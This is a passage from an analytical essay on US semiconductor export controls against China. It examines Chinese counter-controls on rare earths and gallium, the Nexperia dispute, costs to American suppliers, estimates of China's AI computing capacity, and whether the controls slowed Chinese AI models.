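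Software is a better test of the dependence argument, because Nvidia's CUDA software ties developers to its chips. Kumar and Sahu describe how DeepSeek and Huawei engineers worked together before DeepSeek released its V4 model in 2026, so that it could run on Huawei's chips from the start. Eight Chinese chipmakers had adapted their products to V4 by release day. That is a real loss for Nvidia, but training is harder to move to other chips than running a finished model, and several accounts say DeepSeek trained V4 on a mixture of Nvidia and Huawei chips.

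#### Patents and firms

Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei looked for the effect in company and patent data, using citations between American and Chinese patents to measure how far the two countries' technologies were diverging. They found that Chinese companies in diverging fields tended to produce more patents but had lower productivity and market value. This pattern is consistent with costly duplication, in which engineers reinvent things their employers used to buy. However, the data covers the first two decades of the century, before the controls applied to China as a whole. Patent counts are also weak evidence of whether anyone can manufacture the inventions at a reasonable yield.

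A study of the 2022 controls would have to compare technologies that the United States restricted with similar ones that it did not. This comparison could overstate the controls' effect on Chinese patenting, because American officials restricted fields that were strategically important, and Chinese officials had been subsidising them for the same reason. Suppose Chinese patents grew by 60 per cent in the restricted fields and 30 per cent in the others. If the restricted fields were already growing 20 points faster before the controls, only 10 points of the 30-point difference remain to explain, and some of those may be due to subsidies that Beijing would have increased anyway.

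Data on Chinese companies cannot fully solve this problem, because no one can observe how those companies would have developed if China had wanted self-reliance just as much but faced no controls. The AI boom makes the problem harder. Demand for AI chips rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, weeks after the first large controls, and would have drawn money into Chinese chip companies under any policy.

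The sales offers of 2025 and 2026 don't settle the dispute either. Beijing's refusal shows that relaxing controls did not restore the old dependence. Supporters of sales can answer that the controls had already damaged China's trust in the supply, and that China might have behaved differently if it had never lost access to American chips. They may be right about the past, but this is a weaker argument for selling now, because it assumes that Chinese leaders still lack that trust.

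### When a security control becomes part of a trade deal

Chinese companies will depend on American chips only if the supply is reliable. A company that builds a data centre around Nvidia's chips needs spare parts, repairs and further deliveries for years. When American permission to sell them depends on the latest trade talks, a sensible Chinese buyer takes the chips on offer and keeps developing for Huawei's chips as well. The reversals in American policy therefore undermined the strategy they were meant to support, which was to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips.

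Changes in export rules also make planning difficult for sellers. AI chips take months to produce, so Nvidia has to order wafers before it knows whether it will be allowed to sell the chips. It took a multibillion-dollar charge on the H20 when the rule changed. Harvey Jones, the chair of Nvidia's board, said in November 2026 that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

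The payment also strengthens the European complaint of a double standard over ASML. If an H200 is dangerous in Chinese hands, paying 25 per cent to the US Treasury does not make it safer, and charging for permission makes the American position look commercially motivated.

A government that earns money from each sale may also review applications less strictly. Three people told The Information that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Every Nvidia and AMD application in the released records rated the risk of diversion as "low", according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Mast said two companies named in Nvidia's applications were suspected smuggling fronts. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's list of alleged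 Chinese military companies, though some approved buyers were added only after BIS had cleared their licences. BIS replied that several agencies take part in its decisions, and financial analyst Stacy Rasgon pointed out that it had approved only about one chip in four.

#### Whether the charges are legal

The US Constitution forbids taxes on goods exported from any state, and the Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging a fee in connection with a licence application. The 15 per cent share of H20 revenue appears to conflict with both. In 1998 the Supreme Court held that a harbour tax could not apply to exports because it depended on the value of the cargo rather than the services the exporter used. A share of revenue also depends on the value of the goods. The government could reply that Nvidia agreed to pay, and that chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China are not exported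 from any state. Nvidia told investors in August 2025 that no published regulation required the payment.

Under the H200 arrangement, TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but they go to the United States before China. The US government collects a 25 per cent tariff when they arrive, which is $7,500 on a chip with a declared value of $30,000. A tax on imports is much easier to defend legally than a tax on exports, but a challenger could still argue that a duty aimed at chips passing through on their way to China is in effect an export tax.

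It may be hard to find anyone to bring the case. Nvidia and AMD wanted the licences and accepted the terms, and a competitor or an ordinary taxpayer would struggle to show the direct injury that American courts require.

In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). The bill would let Congress block AI chip exports to adversaries, and would also ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for two years. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, opposed it and endorsed a post saying it would handicap the president's ability to position the United States against China.

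## China's counter-controls and the costs to the controlling countries

Besides refusing American chips, China can withhold materials that American and allied factories need. A government that exploits a chokepoint gives its target a reason to look for one too. Chipmaking, carmaking and weapons production all depend on inputs that come mostly from China. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, some of which are used in the strongest magnets, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

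Such inputs give China leverage even though they are cheap. A carmaker that lacks a $5 magnet for a steering motor cannot finish a $40,000 car, so it would pay far more than $5 to get one. Low prices also helped China gain this leverage, because refining offered too little profit to attract many competitors.

### From gallium to magnets

Most of China's mineral controls came within days of an American or allied measure.

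| Announced | Chinese measure | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| 3 July 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | The Netherlands published its DUV rule on 30 June |
| 20 October 2023 | Licences for more types of graphite | BIS widened the chip controls on 17 October |
| 3 December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | BIS restricted HBM and more toolmaking on 2 December |
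| 4 April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them | President Trump announced worldwide tariffs on 2 April |
| 9 October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths and some goods made abroad | BIS published its rule on affiliates on 29 September |

The dates suggest retaliation, although the April 2025 measure answered tariffs rather than chip controls.

Gallium is used in radar and power chips, and germanium in infrared lenses and optical fibre. China produced about 98 per cent of the world's primary gallium in 2023, and its recorded exports of both metals fell to zero that August, the first month in which exporters needed licences. Prices outside China rose steeply over the next two years. But the quantities were small, and the US Geological Survey estimated in November 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on both metals would cut American GDP by $3.4 billion, or about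 0.01 per cent.

China also had trouble preventing diversion under its December 2024 ban, as the United States had with chips. Reuters reported that over the next five months, the United States imported roughly as much antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico as in the previous three years combined.

China's controls on rare earths did much more harm. The April 2025 rules required a licence for each shipment, and Chinese officials issued licences slowly. China's magnet exports in May were 74 per cent lower than a year earlier, and European prices for dysprosium, which keeps magnets working at high temperatures, roughly tripled within a month. Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week in May, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift model in Japan.

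Controls on materials take effect faster than controls on machines, because a car factory uses magnets every day and may hold only a few weeks' supply. But they may also be easier to escape. Refining rare earths is difficult and dirty, but other countries have done it before, which is not true of building EUV machines.

### The October 2025 rules

In October 2025 China copied the American method of controlling goods made abroad. Under the new rules, a foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export certain magnets and other materials if listed Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 per cent or more of their value. A German firm would have needed Beijing's permission to sell a $100 magnet to France if the magnet contained ten cents' worth of those materials. The usual American de minimis threshold is 25 per cent, or $25 in this example. China also claimed authority over listed goods that foreigners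 made with Chinese rare-earth technology, much as the American foreign direct product rule covers chips made with American equipment.

The rules singled out the chip industry. Officials would decide case by case whether to allow exports of materials for logic chips at 14 nm or below, for advanced memory, and for the machines that make these chips. China could therefore have delayed supplies to TSMC or ASML without banning them.

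Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods and export controls on "critical software". After he met Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October, both governments suspended their newest measures for a year. On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension until 10 January 2027, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. The suspension never covered the licence requirement for the seven rare earths listed in April 2025, and that requirement remains in force, according to Global Rift.

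China has suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027, but it still forbids sales of dual-use goods to the American military, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

### The affiliates rule

The American measure in this exchange concerned ownership. BIS had previously treated a listed company's subsidiary as a separate business, so an exporter could sell to it unless BIS had listed it too. A listed company could therefore get around its listing by setting up a subsidiary under a new name.

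The September 2025 rule extended the restrictions to any company in which listed firms together own 50 per cent or more. For example, it covers a company in which one listed firm owns 30 per cent and another owns 25 per cent. Indirect ownership also counts, as PolicyRisk's *One-Year Halt on Tighter Export Rules for Watchlisted Firms* (2025) explains.

The Affiliates Rule closed a loophole, but it left exporters to find out who owned their customers. Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks Across Industries* (2026) warned in August that hospitals, banks and universities might have to check the ownership of customers, suppliers and lenders that had never appeared on any list. A small exporter can search a list of names in minutes, but tracing ownership is harder because Chinese shareholdings can run through several layers of private companies.

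The rule was in force for about six weeks before the truce. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027, the day China's pause on the October rare-earth rules ends.

### Nexperia

The most disruptive dispute of that autumn involved basic chips made by Nexperia, a company based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen. Nexperia makes more than 100 billion diodes, transistors and other simple parts a year. Many cost a few cents, and cars contain hundreds of them. Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024, so the affiliates rule applied to Nexperia as well.

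On 30 September 2025, a day after BIS published the rule, the Dutch government used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to take power over Nexperia's major decisions. A Dutch court also suspended the company's Chinese chief executive. The government said it acted because of serious management failings and a risk that knowledge would leave Europe. Court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace its chief executive to get an exemption. The Dutch denied acting on American orders, but American pressure and the government's stated concerns may both have played a part.

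On 4 October China barred Nexperia's Chinese unit from exporting. Nexperia made many of its chips in Germany and Britain but sent about 70 per cent of its European output to China for packaging, mostly to a plant in Dongguan, and the finished parts could no longer leave the country. Carmakers had few of the parts in stock and could not switch suppliers quickly, because they have to test a new supplier's components before putting them in a car. Honda stopped a plant in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada, and later put the loss at about 110,000 vehicles.

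China began to exempt civilian orders in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. But by then the Dutch headquarters and the Chinese unit were in open conflict, and the headquarters had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan. Withdrawing the government orders within a few weeks could not make the two parts of the company work together again.

The chokepoint in this case was a plant that packaged cheap parts and would not have appeared on most lists of strategic technologies. American officials wrote the affiliates rule to stop Chinese companies from evading export controls, but some of the heaviest costs fell on car factories in North America.

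### China's draft controls on AI technology

In October 2026 China proposed adding 40 entries to its catalogue of export-controlled technologies: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The draft would ban exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The proposed bans cover technologies including the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. Methods for designing stacked AI chips would be restricted.

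The draft covers deploying a restricted model on servers abroad, but not using one through a website, an app or a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). BIS long drew a similar line for chips, treating shipping a chip abroad as an export, but not renting out access to one.

Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers is exempt. The exemption does not automatically cover a new model, because the model is not public until its developer releases the weights. The commerce ministry promised simplified licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly.

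The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) already requires exporters to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control. The requirement applies until the final catalogue takes effect and also covers transfers that were under way on 16 October. The public comment period closed on 15 November.

The ministry says the controls are partly meant to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes and modifies malware on its own, and don't target any particular country. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor quoted by Global Times, adds that they should stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" China's best technology.

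The draft gives China little immediate leverage over the United States, because American factories can run without Chinese language models. Its AI provisions look more like an attempt to keep a future lead than like the rare-earth rules. The solar entries could do more harm, because they also cover key equipment and Chinese companies dominate the solar industry.

### What American suppliers lost

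Export controls also cost the companies that have to obey them. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) measured these costs in the most detail in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report. They collected every Chinese organisation on three BIS lists, including the Entity List, and used supply-chain records to find their American suppliers. From three years before each listing to three years after, they compared the affected suppliers with companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customer.

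| Outcome for affected suppliers | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Share price, within 20 days of a listing | −2.5% |
| Revenue | −8.6% |
| Employees | −6.6% |
| Operating profit | −25% of the average |
| Capital investment | No significant change |

Banks also lent these suppliers less through term loans, charged them higher interest and gave them less time to repay.

The fall in share prices reduced the average supplier's market value by $857 million. Across the 156 suppliers, the loss totals about $130 billion, the study's best-known figure. This total adds up investors' reactions to listings between 2010 and 2022, so it is not an annual cost, and it covers many industries besides chips.

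The estimated effects on revenue and jobs may be exaggerated because Crosignani and colleagues left out 17 suppliers whose share price did not react most strongly to their customer's first listing. They report similar but noisier results with those suppliers included.

U.S. suppliers lost more business than the rules required. They became more likely to drop unlisted Chinese customers, perhaps because those customers might resell to listed firms or be listed next. Within three years, they had not made up for the losses with new customers at home or in allied countries. The listed Chinese companies found new Chinese suppliers, and their existing suppliers outside the United States earned more. The gain was larger for suppliers in countries allied with the United States, which is empirical evidence of backfilling.

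*CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a US Census Bureau study, found similar side effects after the United States restricted exports to Russia in 2014. Affected firms also exported less of other products and less to other countries, and their average payroll fell.

The Internet Governance Project, which opposes the chip controls, concludes that they cost American companies more than Chinese ones. It cites a higher Federal Reserve estimate of stock-market losses, $158 billion for American suppliers and $18 billion for their Chinese targets. The comparison is weak because Huawei, the most important target, has no publicly traded shares, so its losses cannot appear in these figures.

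### Why another study found no harm

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* was much more reassuring. It covered the 30 companies in the main American chip-stock index and used their statements to investors to separate those the controls affected from the rest. In the two years after October 2022, affected companies spent 68 per cent more on research than in the two years before, while the others spent 27 per cent more. After the Huawei listing in 2019, both groups raised research spending by about 30 per cent.

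Both studies can be right, partly because they measure different things. A company can lose sales and lay off staff without cutting its research budget, and Crosignani and colleagues found no significant cut in investment. They also mostly studied listings of individual customers before 2022, whereas the larger CSIS result covers the AI boom years.

The boom makes the 68 per cent hard to interpret. BIS restricted AI chips and the tools for making them, so the affected companies were the ones that gained most when demand for AI chips took off. If their research spending would have grown by 85 per cent without the controls, then the controls slowed its growth, even though it still grew much faster than the other companies' spending. CSIS names this as one possible explanation. The sample also favours firms that had done well, because it consists of companies that were in the index in September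 2024, two years after the controls began.

The CSIS result counts against the claim that losing Chinese customers had already left American chipmakers badly short of research money, but I would not read it as evidence that controls are harmless.

### Sales that grew under the controls

The companies that complained most about the controls have mostly kept growing. Rhodium Group's *Appendix Freeze in Place* (2022) forecast that four American toolmakers would lose $1.4 billion to $5.2 billion a year of their $16.2 billion in Chinese sales. Yet the largest, Applied Materials, had about $10 billion in sales to China in its 2024 financial year, up from $7.5 billion in 2021. Chinese factories were stockpiling, and they were also expanding production of older chips, which the rules still allowed.

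ASML expects to sell more than twice as much to China in 2026 as it did in 2022. Nvidia's total revenue rose from $27 billion in the financial year ending in January 2023 to about $216 billion three years later. RealClearWorld's *The Limits of U.S. Export Controls on China* (2025) cites estimates that China provided 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue before October 2022. That share was worth between $2 billion and $3 billion a year, about as much as Nvidia earned from licensed chips for China in the quarter ending in October 2026.

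The cost of the controls to these companies is the difference between what they sold and what they could have sold, which these figures do not measure. For Nvidia, that difference may be tens of billions of dollars in a year when it has chips to spare. Toolmakers could also lose money under rules that have not yet taken full effect. Applied Materials said in October 2025 that the affiliates rule would cost it about $600 million in the following financial year, a loss that the truce postponed.

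Market shares suggest a larger shift towards other suppliers. The Internet Governance Project reports that China's imports of chipmaking equipment reached a record $51.1 billion, while the American share fell from 23 to 9 per cent in ten years. But part of the growth came from Singapore, where American toolmakers have factories, so the figures overstate how much business American companies lost.

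Forecasts of much larger losses usually assume much stricter controls. *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025) estimates that American chip companies would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year after a complete break with China. Only $9 billion of that would go to companies in mainland China. South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese firms would gain $62 billion between them, so the cost to American firms depends heavily on what allies do.

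### Whether the counter-controls changed American decisions

The clearest evidence that China's counter-controls influenced US controls is the paired suspension of the US affiliates rule and China's October rare-earth rules. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) reports that the extensions to January followed a video call between US and Chinese trade negotiators.

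Two similar exchanges took place earlier in 2025. In May the Commerce Department told the main suppliers of chip design software to stop selling to China, and it lifted the restriction in early July after China agreed to speed up rare-earth licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then linked the resumption of H20 chip sales to China's supply of rare-earth magnets.

China's licensing requirements for gallium and germanium did not stop BIS from tightening the chip controls in October 2023 and December 2024. In November 2026, ten days after the truce extension, BIS restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips. China could have let its suspended ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports resume later that month, but it extended the suspension on 24 November.

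American restraint can have other causes too. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* describes the agency as relatively inactive for most of the Trump administration's first year and a half, and attributes this partly to staff turnover and a long government shutdown. The administration also wanted American companies to sell more abroad, and Nvidia was lobbying for the H20 before Lutnick mentioned magnets.

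China has had the most success against measures that were only weeks or months old. Washington suspended or relaxed the affiliates rule, the software restriction and the H20 licence requirement soon after introducing them, but kept the main controls of 2022 to 2024 on chipmaking tools. A new rule has fewer defenders and is easier to trade away. Rare earths also gave China more bargaining power than gallium had, because a shortage of them could close car factories within weeks.

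That advantage may not last, because China's use of it has given the United States a reason to pay for alternatives. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare-earth mine. It also guaranteed the company $110 a kilogram for its main magnet metals for ten years, nearly twice the market price at the time.

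## What the controls did to China's computing capacity and AI models

The drawbacks of the controls are justified only if the controls hold China back. They could do so by leaving China with fewer chips, weaker AI models or less capable armed forces. People on both sides of the dispute often cite evidence about one of these outcomes as if it settled the other two.

### How much computing power China has

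No government publishes a count of China's AI chips that outsiders can check, so analysts make their own estimates. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a pair of articles written soon after the Super Micro indictment of March 2026, used two opposite approaches. Aqib Zakaria added up the supply.

| Source of computing power | Estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
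| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

Company reports support the figures for legal imports and Chinese production. The rental figure is much weaker because Zakaria simulated the size of known projects in Southeast Asia and elsewhere, then scaled up the result to allow for projects nobody has found. Smuggled and rented chips together make up 52 per cent of his total, close to the "almost half" that Grunewald estimated in November.

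Other estimates of rented computing power are no more certain. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) relayed a forecast in October of 1 million H100e for 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but this predates the new licence requirement. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) calculated that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could add more than 60 per cent to China's own computing power.

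Nick Corvino, in the second ChinaTalk article, started from the work that Chinese AI systems do:

1. Running chatbots, business software, recommendations, surveillance and so on takes about 237,000 H100e working around the clock.
2. Chips that run models are busy about 55 per cent of the time, so this work requires 431,000 H100e.
3. Training requires another 128,000, which makes roughly 558,000.
4. Only about 20 per cent of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, because others are in transit, in reserve or waiting for installation. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives 2.8 million.

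The two totals match almost exactly, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the last step divides 558,000 by 20 per cent, which is a guess. At 10 per cent the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30 per cent 1.9 million. Corvino also seems to allow for idle chips twice, since the 558,000 already includes them. On Corvino's figures, about 271,000 H100e are working at an average moment, and dividing that by 20 per cent gives 1.4 million.

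An official Chinese figure may be a better check. A speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, cited by a ChinaTalk reader, put the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, as such Chinese figures usually do, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, compared with Zakaria's total of 1.8 million without the rented chips.

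### Shares of the world total

Epoch AI put the world's stock of leading AI chips at about 20 million H100e when Zakaria wrote. China's share was therefore about 14 per cent including rented chips, or 9 per cent excluding them. The lower figure fits Epoch AI's separate analysis of customs and production data, in which about 10 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in China and 72 per cent in the United States.

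The difference between owning and using a chip explains some apparent contradictions. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks ownership, so it lists an H100 that Alibaba rents in Malaysia under the company that bought it. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* cites a much higher American share, 96 per cent, from Stanford's AI Index. That figure groups chips by designer, so an Nvidia chip in Shanghai counts as American.

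These figures also date quickly. World capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). At that rate, a world total of 20 million H100e would grow to 66 million in a year, and China would need more than 9 million to keep a 14 per cent share. Its share is probably falling, since Huawei's expected output for 2026 is under 1 million and few H200s have arrived. But China may have more capacity than analysts can see. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their data on Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound because so much of the country's computing infrastructure is hidden.

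### Why counting chips gives a different ratio

China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only 10 per cent of their total computing power, according to yam News' *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026), a Taiwanese report on Epoch AI's data. The average chip in China therefore has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere.

The H20 accounts for much of the difference. Zakaria estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s and 116,000 H800s. The H20s outnumber the H800s by 13 to 1 but supply less than twice as much computing power (224,000 H100 equivalents against 116,000).

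CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that the United States would have 14.3 million chips and China 4.6 million at the end of 2025, a ratio of about three to one. The ratio is about seven to one in Epoch AI's data, which measure computing power in H100 equivalents. That measure is a better guide to training capacity than chip counts, but it gives too little weight to the H20's fast memory, so China's disadvantage in running models is probably smaller than seven to one.

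### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

National totals rest on many assumptions, but outsiders can photograph a single site. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, examines a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. It uses satellite images to measure the cooling equipment and calculate how much heat that equipment can remove, which limits how much electricity the servers can use. Four buildings had the dense cooling that AI chips need, enough for 286 megawatts. Coloured blurs on the cooling fans, a sign that they were turning, helped show that three of the four buildings were already running.

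The chips were not visible by satellite, so Cottier and Bye inferred their number from Huawei's estimated sales, assuming four months between sale and installation. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, which together supply 81,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 has roughly 1.1 million H100e, which is more computing power than Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026.

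Cottier and Bye blame the chips. China has plenty of electricity, but the export controls leave Huawei with fewer and less efficient chips than Nvidia. Horinger had already taken about 11 per cent of 910Cs sold. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the power use of the working buildings at 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws at most about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, and newer Nvidia models are more efficient. Epoch AI projects only 141,000 H100e at Horinger by early 2028.

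Horinger may not be China's largest site, though. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that another campus in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, has 123,000 H100e, which would be about 11 per cent of Colossus 2. Epoch AI expects that campus to reach 388,000 H100e in the third quarter of 2027. Comparing single sites also leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### How far behind the models are

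Chinese models are much closer to American ones in capability than these ratios suggest. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that they had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The lag is the time between an American model first reaching a given score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and a Chinese model doing so. The index relies on the method of Ho and colleagues.

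Estimates from November 2026 rely more on commentators' judgement than on a published index. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the American lead at six to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a lag of up to nine months. In May 2025 the security company Recorded Future (2025) estimated a lag of three to six months. The gap may have widened since then, but the estimates come from different people using different methods, and all fall within or close to Epoch AI's earlier range.

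The index has weaknesses of its own. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, and a model trained on a rival's answers may do better on familiar questions than on new work. The index also leaves out models that companies have not yet made available for outsiders to test.

The lag in months also depends on how fast models improve, so it can shrink even when the gap in capability does not. Suppose the best Chinese model is six points behind and American models gain 12 points a year. The lag is then six months. If progress on both sides doubles to 24 points a year and the gap stays at six points, the lag falls to three months.

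### Why a large chip gap can produce a short model gap

Capability rises slowly with computing power. On Ho and colleagues' scale, having a seventh of the leader's computing power lowers capability by about 0.33 points, or seven months of progress at the recent pace. The observed lag is therefore about what one would expect from the national chip ratio. This could be a coincidence, because individual companies, not countries, train models.

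American computing power is divided among many companies. *Why America Wins*, a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, gives Google about 15 per cent of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5 to 10 per cent and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. If China had 15 per cent and put two-thirds of it into one project, that project would match or exceed OpenAI. CSIS similarly argues that China needs only one laboratory with enough chips, but expects this strategy to fail once a single model requires millions of them. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ operations suggests that point may be further off than CSIS expected.

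Chinese developers also benefit from better algorithms and from copying American models' outputs, which narrows the model gap without adding chips.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that much of the chip shortage's effect may be on how widely a country can use AI rather than on its models' test scores. Corvino estimates that training accounts for less than a quarter of the minimum number of chips China needs.

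The evidence on use is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Corvino guesses that Chinese businesses use AI models about 40 per cent as much as American businesses do. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. A shortage of chips could explain both figures, but so could low prices and customers who are slower to adopt AI.

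### What outsiders know about military use

BIS gave military uses as its main reason for the 2022 rule, but these are the hardest to measure because, as Corvino notes, military AI leaves almost no public trace. The estimate of China's computing needs includes a combined 45,000 H100e for surveillance, industrial systems and military-related work, and Corvino trusts that number least.

Procurement records, the main public source, show that the armed forces and institutions close to them want AI. In some records the buyers name the product, as in the DeepSeek requests that Bresnick found. In January 2024 Reuters reported tender records showing that the Harbin Institute of Technology, a university on the Entity List, had bought six A100s in May 2023. So at least some listed buyers got banned chips despite the controls.

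Procurement records rarely show what a buyer did with a chip or whether it improved a weapon. A tender may not lead to a delivery, and the most sensitive purchases are unlikely to appear in public. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, searched six months of government records for diverted chips and counted only those named in the documents. It says its findings almost certainly understate the total.

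Links between institutions are also weak evidence. For Peking University, C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) cites an Australian database of Chinese universities' defence ties. But a university can have both a military laboratory and thousands of civilian researchers, and an investigator cannot tell from the purchase alone which of them used the chips.

National totals are of little help here. Six A100s have the computing power of about two H100s, which is roughly three millionths of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China. The controls are more likely to limit military projects that need thousands of chips, but the public evidence does not show whether they have done so.

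### The China nobody can observe

No other country is similar enough to China to show what would have happened there without the controls. The policy also kept changing, and Chinese companies could rent chips abroad throughout. DeepSeek's V3 was trained on H800s, so it is evidence about the 2022 rule, which had loopholes, even though the model came out more than a year after BIS tightened that rule. Chips work for years, so a later model may still depend on chips bought legally before the rules changed.

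Chinese companies also have fewer chips because they have less money to spend. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that both limited capital and export controls held back Chinese laboratories. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Even without controls, Chinese companies would probably have bought fewer chips than American companies. But the two causes are hard to separate, because a company that cannot buy the best chips has less reason to raise money for them.

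Any rough estimate of the computing capacity China lost to the controls depends heavily on the assumptions. American Action Forum puts Nvidia's share of world capacity at 67 per cent, or about 13.4 million of the 20 million H100e. If China had kept buying a quarter of Nvidia's output, as it did before the controls, it would have about 3.35 million H100e from Nvidia. Adding the Chinese-made chips brings the total to 4.25 million, compared with the 1.8 million that Zakaria counts inside the country. On Ho and colleagues' scale, that difference equals about three months of progress, or about six weeks if rented chips count as China's.

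This calculation could overstate the controls' effect because it assumes that, without them, Chinese companies could have afforded so many Nvidia chips and Huawei would have made just as many of its own. It could also understate the effect, since it ignores research and the number of users a company can serve, and measures the stock at the end of 2025, before the gap in new production had its full effect.

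### Did they work?

Those who think the controls worked can point to scarcity. In September 2026 Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*), though one cluster for foreign customers opened in November. Chinese buyers have offered several times the normal price for banned servers, which they would not do if domestic chips were an adequate substitute.

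Nvidia's lead over Huawei in production, already about 25-fold, is also likely to grow. By 2028 Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which makes a gap of about a hundredfold. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that 3 million imported H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. (It also claims that a hundredfold increase by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output, which is hard to square with Epoch AI's figures.)

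On this view, Chinese models have stayed close mainly because of gaps in the controls. Anthropic's *2028*, an essay on competition with China, calls the controls "incredibly successful" and urges Washington to close the remaining loopholes and stop distillation. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from both measures, but the large share of smuggled and rented chips supports its argument.

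The controls arguably failed to prevent what the United States wanted to prevent. In 2022, BIS objected to China being able to make advanced chips at all, but SMIC and Huawei now make them. Chinese developers match most new American capabilities within a year, and that delay offers little protection if the capability itself is dangerous. Half of China's computing power comes from smuggling and rentals, and there is no public evidence that any weapons project has stopped.

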